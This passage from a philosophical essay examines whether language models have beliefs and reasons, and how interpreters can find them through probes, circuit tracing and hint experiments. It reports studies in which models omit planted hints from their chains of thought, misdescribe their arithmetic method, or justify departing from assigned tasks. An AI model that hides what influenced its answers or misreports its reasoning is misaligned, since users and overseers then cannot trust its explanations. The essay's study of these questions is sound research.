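A small change in the wording of a question can produce a very different answer from a model, so it is hard to find one set of beliefs and goals behind all its answers. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation involves a new agent with its own beliefs. The other is that a model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its outputs vary because they don't always match its beliefs.

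If either reply is right, a model's reasons are harder to find out. An interpreter of the lawyer could judge what his belief rested on by looking at what he had done on other occasions. If each conversation involves a new agent, there are no other occasions to look at. If a model's outputs depend on what will please the user, its explanations probably do too.

The best behavioural evidence comes from coding agents, which are models with access to tools such as code editors. They can divide a large task into parts, write a plan, follow it and revise it when a test fails, so it is natural to describe them as having beliefs about the code and intentions about what to do next. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set the agents' goals, that the agents typically begin each session with no memory of the last, and that their apparent goals may be a mix of tendencies from different stages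 of training. They conclude that models have internal representations of the world, but that it is an open question whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

### Bats, Peano and meaningless words

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words mean nothing because it has no suitable intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees a cricket or baseball bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is, but most people would still judge that she has said something false, so what she said depends on what she had in mind.

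On their view, nothing in a model could play this part. Engineers train it to predict tokens, so any beliefs it has are about which tokens tend to occur together. The token "bat" also gets the same numbers whether the text is about animals or sport.

That last point is true only of the numbers a model starts with. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that later layers recalculate them using the earlier words, so "bat" can have different numbers after "cricket" than after "cave". Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that we could interpret any such numbers in infinitely many ways, but we could say the same about the activity of Sita's neurons. In their view, Sita's concepts have a definite meaning because the concepts correspond systematically to what they represent. Researchers can look for a similar correspondence inside a model.

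Other philosophers think a model can refer to things without any such inner states. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen discuss a student who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, but the student has still said something about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him. She can do this because she picked up the name from people who use it for Peano, and Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that someone who borrows a name must at least intend to use it as others do. In an example from Saul Kripke, a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor when he uses it.

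If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model that gives a reason for its answer hasn't reported anything, so it can't be wrong about its reason. They accept that people could still learn from the text. The experiments on stated reasons would then test whether the text is a useful guide to what caused the answer, which an interpreter would want to know in any case.

### Logging a system's thoughts

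In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes to work out what a system believes and wants from facts about its computations. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to go on, while Lewis imagined having all the physical facts about Karl. Nobody has such facts about a person, but researchers can inspect every number in a model and rerun it under different conditions, so Lewis's thought experiment has become something like a practical project.

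Chalmers wants to build a thought logger, a program that would list a system's most important attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A list of active concepts wouldn't be enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are active, the system may be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The log would also need to record the system's attitude to each proposition, since the system could have it as a goal, treat it as true or only suppose it.

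He also proposes reason logging, which would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the first played a substantial role in forming the second. The lawyer's interpreter needed exactly this kind of log. But it would apparently also link Fiona's beliefs about the weather and the umbrella, even though only a glitch in her brain connected them, so its designers would still need an account of when a cause is also a reason.

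Chalmers avoids the dispute about whether models have minds by using a notion of attitude broad enough to cover even a thermostat, which represents the temperature and has a target. This lets researchers continue their work without resolving the dispute. But it doesn't settle whether a model's answers can be justified, because a thermostat can be reliable and still hardly count as justified in thinking that the room is cold.

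### Probes, edits and the wrong concepts

To build a thought logger, researchers would need a way to tell what a model's internal states represent. The best-known evidence comes from a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They trained probes, which are small separate programs, to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

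A probe can succeed by finding information that the model never uses. So the researchers also changed the activity for a black piece on a certain square into the activity for a white one. The model then produced moves that suited the altered board. This is much better evidence that the activity represented the board, because the activity both reflected the state of the game and affected the moves.

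Other interventions have had more mixed results. Researchers have edited a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises people who want to see it to fly there. But as Chalmers points out, the edit doesn't make the model complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome could name the city when asked about the tower and the tower when asked about the city. The edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief, although a reader who saw only the travel advice might not notice.

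Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that such methods are too fragile to establish what a model believes unless researchers also study its behaviour in many different settings. One worry is that researchers find the concepts they were already looking for. Probes for the Othello model give very different results if researchers label the squares "mine" and "yours", depending on whose turn it is, rather than black and white. Similarly, a researcher who trains a probe to separate true sentences from false ones may find a state that tracks what experts widely believe, because "true" and "widely believed by experts" would fit nearly all the same sentences in her training data.

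Friedman and Duede also think that current probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose. For example, a doctor may treat a patient for meningitis before the test results arrive because waiting would be dangerous, though she doesn't yet believe that he has it. We can tell that she has only accepted it because she would wait if the treatment were riskier. They think researchers should vary a model's instructions, tools and conversations to see what it does, instead of relying on probes.

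They borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Scientists had studied how weakly electric fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that these signals were mainly communication, and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

This is a good argument for starting with behaviour, and Friedman and Duede don't reject internal methods. But two models, like two jurors, could behave alike in every situation and still have different operative reasons. An interpreter who wants to know a model's reason therefore needs both behavioural and internal evidence. The Othello intervention was convincing because it combined them.

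### Planting a hint

Researchers can also plant a reason and check whether it appears in the model's explanation. Many models now generate a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before the answer. This text becomes part of the input for each token that follows, so it can help cause the answer, unlike a shopper's explanation of a choice she has already made.

In the best-known early experiment, done in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions, arranged so that the correct choice was always (A), followed by a new question. The models became more likely to choose (A) for the new question, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern. These older models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to.

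In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to produce long chains of thought. They gave each model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a statement that someone had obtained the answer without authorisation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude did so in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

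Young then tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. He gave them 498 questions over a total of 41,832 runs.

| Study | Model | Hints acknowledged, when they changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young, 2026 | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of the 12) | 39.7% |
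| Young, 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of the 12) | 89.9% |

Some reasoning models now acknowledge most of the hints that influence them, while others still omit more than half, so it is no longer safe to say that reasoning models usually leave out what influenced them. Young found that a model's training and family predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did. He didn't test any of the leading closed models of 2026, so his results don't show how often those models would acknowledge hints.

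The rates also depend on the method of interpretation. Young used a program that searched for certain patterns of words, and then a panel of three language models as judges. When he scored the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, some of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. The judges had to decide whether a model that wrote something like "the professor suggests B" was admitting an influence or only repeating the question, and the text often doesn't make this clear.

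In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compares the chain of thought with the final answer that the user sees. He examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 per cent of them, the chain of thought contained words related to the hint but the answer didn't. The rate varied widely between models, with 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B. In 11.8 per cent of all cases, neither the chain of thought nor the answer contained such words.

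Young suggests that models recognise the influence of a hint and systematically suppress it in their answers. The gap is real, but this explanation attributes a human motive to the models. An answer to an exam question normally presents the case for that answer, not how someone reached it. A student who copied from her neighbour and then wrote out a sound argument would be hiding something, because she knows that she copied and that she shouldn't have. To attribute the same concealment to a model, an interpreter would need more evidence than a word that appears in one text and not in the other. The evidence would have to show that the model represents the hint as its reason and omits it because of that.

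Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint is right. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 attempted 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Perhaps the model mentions harmful hints because they conflict with the rest of its reasoning, while helpful ones agree with it. If so, a model's failure to mention a hint is least informative when its answer is correct.

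In all these experiments the hint is in the prompt. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which researchers insert a fragment into the chain of thought. One fragment tells the model to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. This tests directly whether the written steps affect the answer, because the researchers can see whether Einstein disappears from it. They can also see whether the model discloses why. Tamera Lanham and colleagues had earlier cut chains of thought short and added mistakes to them, and found that the effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task. So an interpreter can't assume either that the written reasoning produced the answer or that it had no effect.

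A chain of thought can also mislead someone who doesn't know what the task was. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines chains of thought from tasks that required models to be faithful to sources they opposed. In 65.1 per cent of Claude Sonnet's chains of thought, the model justified departing from the task, for example by calling the source misinformation. When GPT-4o failed, it typically reasoned about the document's structure without mentioning the departure. A reader who saw only Claude's reasoning might consider it responsible, because she would assume that the goal was to avoid misinformation, when the instruction was to be faithful to the source.

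### Two ways to add 36 and 59

In the 2025 paper "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered when asked for the sum of 36 and 59. Their method, circuit tracing, replaces parts of the model with simpler components trained to do the same job. The researchers then look for features, which are patterns of activity that people can interpret, and follow how one affects another.

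Researchers found two routes working in parallel. One estimated the sum, while the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Neither route is enough alone, but a sum between 88 and 97 that ends in 5 must be 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens. That method also gives 95, but they found no sign that the model had used it.

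The model's training text contains many explanations of how to add, and most of them describe carrying the 1. So the model probably produced the usual explanation, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought their shoppers had relied on common ideas about what makes people choose. The comparison is limited, because a person who says she carried the 1 may be misremembering what she did, but it isn't clear that the model had any record of its calculation to consult.

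The model's false description of its method doesn't make 95 a poor answer. The arithmetic supports that answer, and the two routes are a good way to find it as long as the rough estimate is close enough. A reliabilist assessing the answer would ask how often these routes lead to the right sum. Someone who relied on the model's explanation would instead assess the school method, and how often that method works reveals nothing about how often the two routes do.

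The trace is also evidence that someone had to interpret. Researchers looked at what activated each feature and what it affected, and decided that one was about rough size and another about last digits. Friedman and Duede's worry about projected concepts therefore applies here too. It is less serious for arithmetic than for most subjects, because everyone agrees on what the last digit of a sum is, and researchers can check a label against thousands of sums.

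### A stiff neck and a professor's opinion

Suppose a model receives an exam question about a student with a fever, a severe headache and a stiff neck. The choices include migraine, sinusitis and meningitis. The prompt adds that a professor of neurology thinks the answer is meningitis. The model correctly answers "meningitis" and explains that a stiff neck with a fever suggests inflammation around the brain. The explanation doesn't mention the professor.

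From the text alone, an interpreter can establish that the model has given the right answer and a good medical argument for it. She can tell that the argument is good because she knows some medicine or can look it up. The text does not strongly support the assumption that the model shares this knowledge, including everything a doctor would take for granted, such as that an injury can also stiffen the neck. Nor does it strongly support the assumption that the model went from the symptom to the diagnosis, as a doctor who wrote those words would have done, since a model could have produced the same words after settling on the professor's answer.

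She can rerun the model with parts of the prompt removed. The table gives invented results for how often the model answers "meningitis" in 100 runs.

| | With the professor's opinion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| With the stiff neck | 97 | 90 |
| Without the stiff neck | 95 | 30 |

If she removes only the professor's opinion, the number of correct answers falls from 97 to 90, so the model hardly needed that hint. If each run would have had a definite outcome without the hint, it made the difference in 7 to 10 of the 97 correct answers. She might conclude that the others depended on the stiff neck.

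If she had removed only the stiff neck, the number would have fallen from 97 to 95, and she might have concluded that the explanation was false and that the answers depended on the professor's opinion. Each test on its own would suggest a different reason. She needs all four results to see that either the symptom or the opinion is usually enough. The same would be true of the argument and the cards for a lawyer who would keep his belief if he had only one of them. The four results still don't show whether the symptom or the opinion produced the answer she first read.

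The interpreter also has to assume that removing a few words changes only what she meant to change. A doctor would treat a question that doesn't mention the neck quite differently from one that says the neck moves freely. A model might not, or it might respond to a change in wording that no doctor would notice. When she judges that two versions of the question differ in only one symptom, she is relying on human medical knowledge about what matters. She is also assuming that the reruns are evidence about the original run, which is hard to defend if each conversation involves a new agent with its own beliefs, but easier if she is asking only how the same program behaves.

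An internal trace could provide evidence about the original run. Suppose researchers find that the words "stiff neck" activated a feature they associate with meningitis, that this feature made the answer "meningitis" more likely, and that the professor's opinion had little effect. If they repeated the run with the feature suppressed and the answer changed, they would have good evidence that the symptom helped cause the answer.

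The feature would be weaker evidence that the model reasoned from the symptom, because "stiff neck" and "meningitis" often occur close together in medical writing, and the feature might respond to the words whatever the rest of the sentence said. The researchers could describe to the model a patient who has no stiff neck, or one whose neck has been stiff since a car crash. If the feature and the answer change as a doctor would expect, the model is responding to what the symptom indicates and not just to the phrase. The researchers therefore have to go back to comparing behaviour in different situations, as Friedman and Duede recommend.

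Even then, they would be projecting if they assumed that the model had followed the same steps as a doctor, in the same order. It might combine several weak associations, none of which a doctor would call a reason, and still be right about patients with stiff necks more often than most doctors. A reliable method can be quite unlike human reasoning, as the model that added 36 and 59 shows.

### A good answer and the reason for it

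A doctor could confirm, without studying the model, that the fever, headache and stiff neck support a diagnosis of meningitis. That support comes from facts about the illness, so it would be just as strong if the model had picked its answer at random. If a model can have justified beliefs, this support gives it at most propositional justification. Whether it also has doxastic justification depends on how it arrived at the answer, which the reruns and the trace are meant to show.

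A hint can be a good reason for an answer even if the model doesn't mention it. If the model relied on the professor, its explanation was misleading, but most people think a neurologist's opinion is good evidence about meningitis. By contrast, if the correct choice had always been (A) in the sample questions, that pattern would be no evidence about the patient's illness. Experimenters who count how often models acknowledge hints are measuring whether the explanations are accurate. An interpreter can't tell from these rates how often the answers were unjustified, because that depends on what kind of hint the model used.

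Different users of the answer may need different information about the model. A doctor who reads the explanation can check it against what she knows and believe the diagnosis because of the symptoms, even if the model only followed the professor. A patient who can't assess the explanation has to trust the model, so he needs to know whether it would have given the right answer if the professor had been wrong. He can't learn that from the explanation, even if it is sound.
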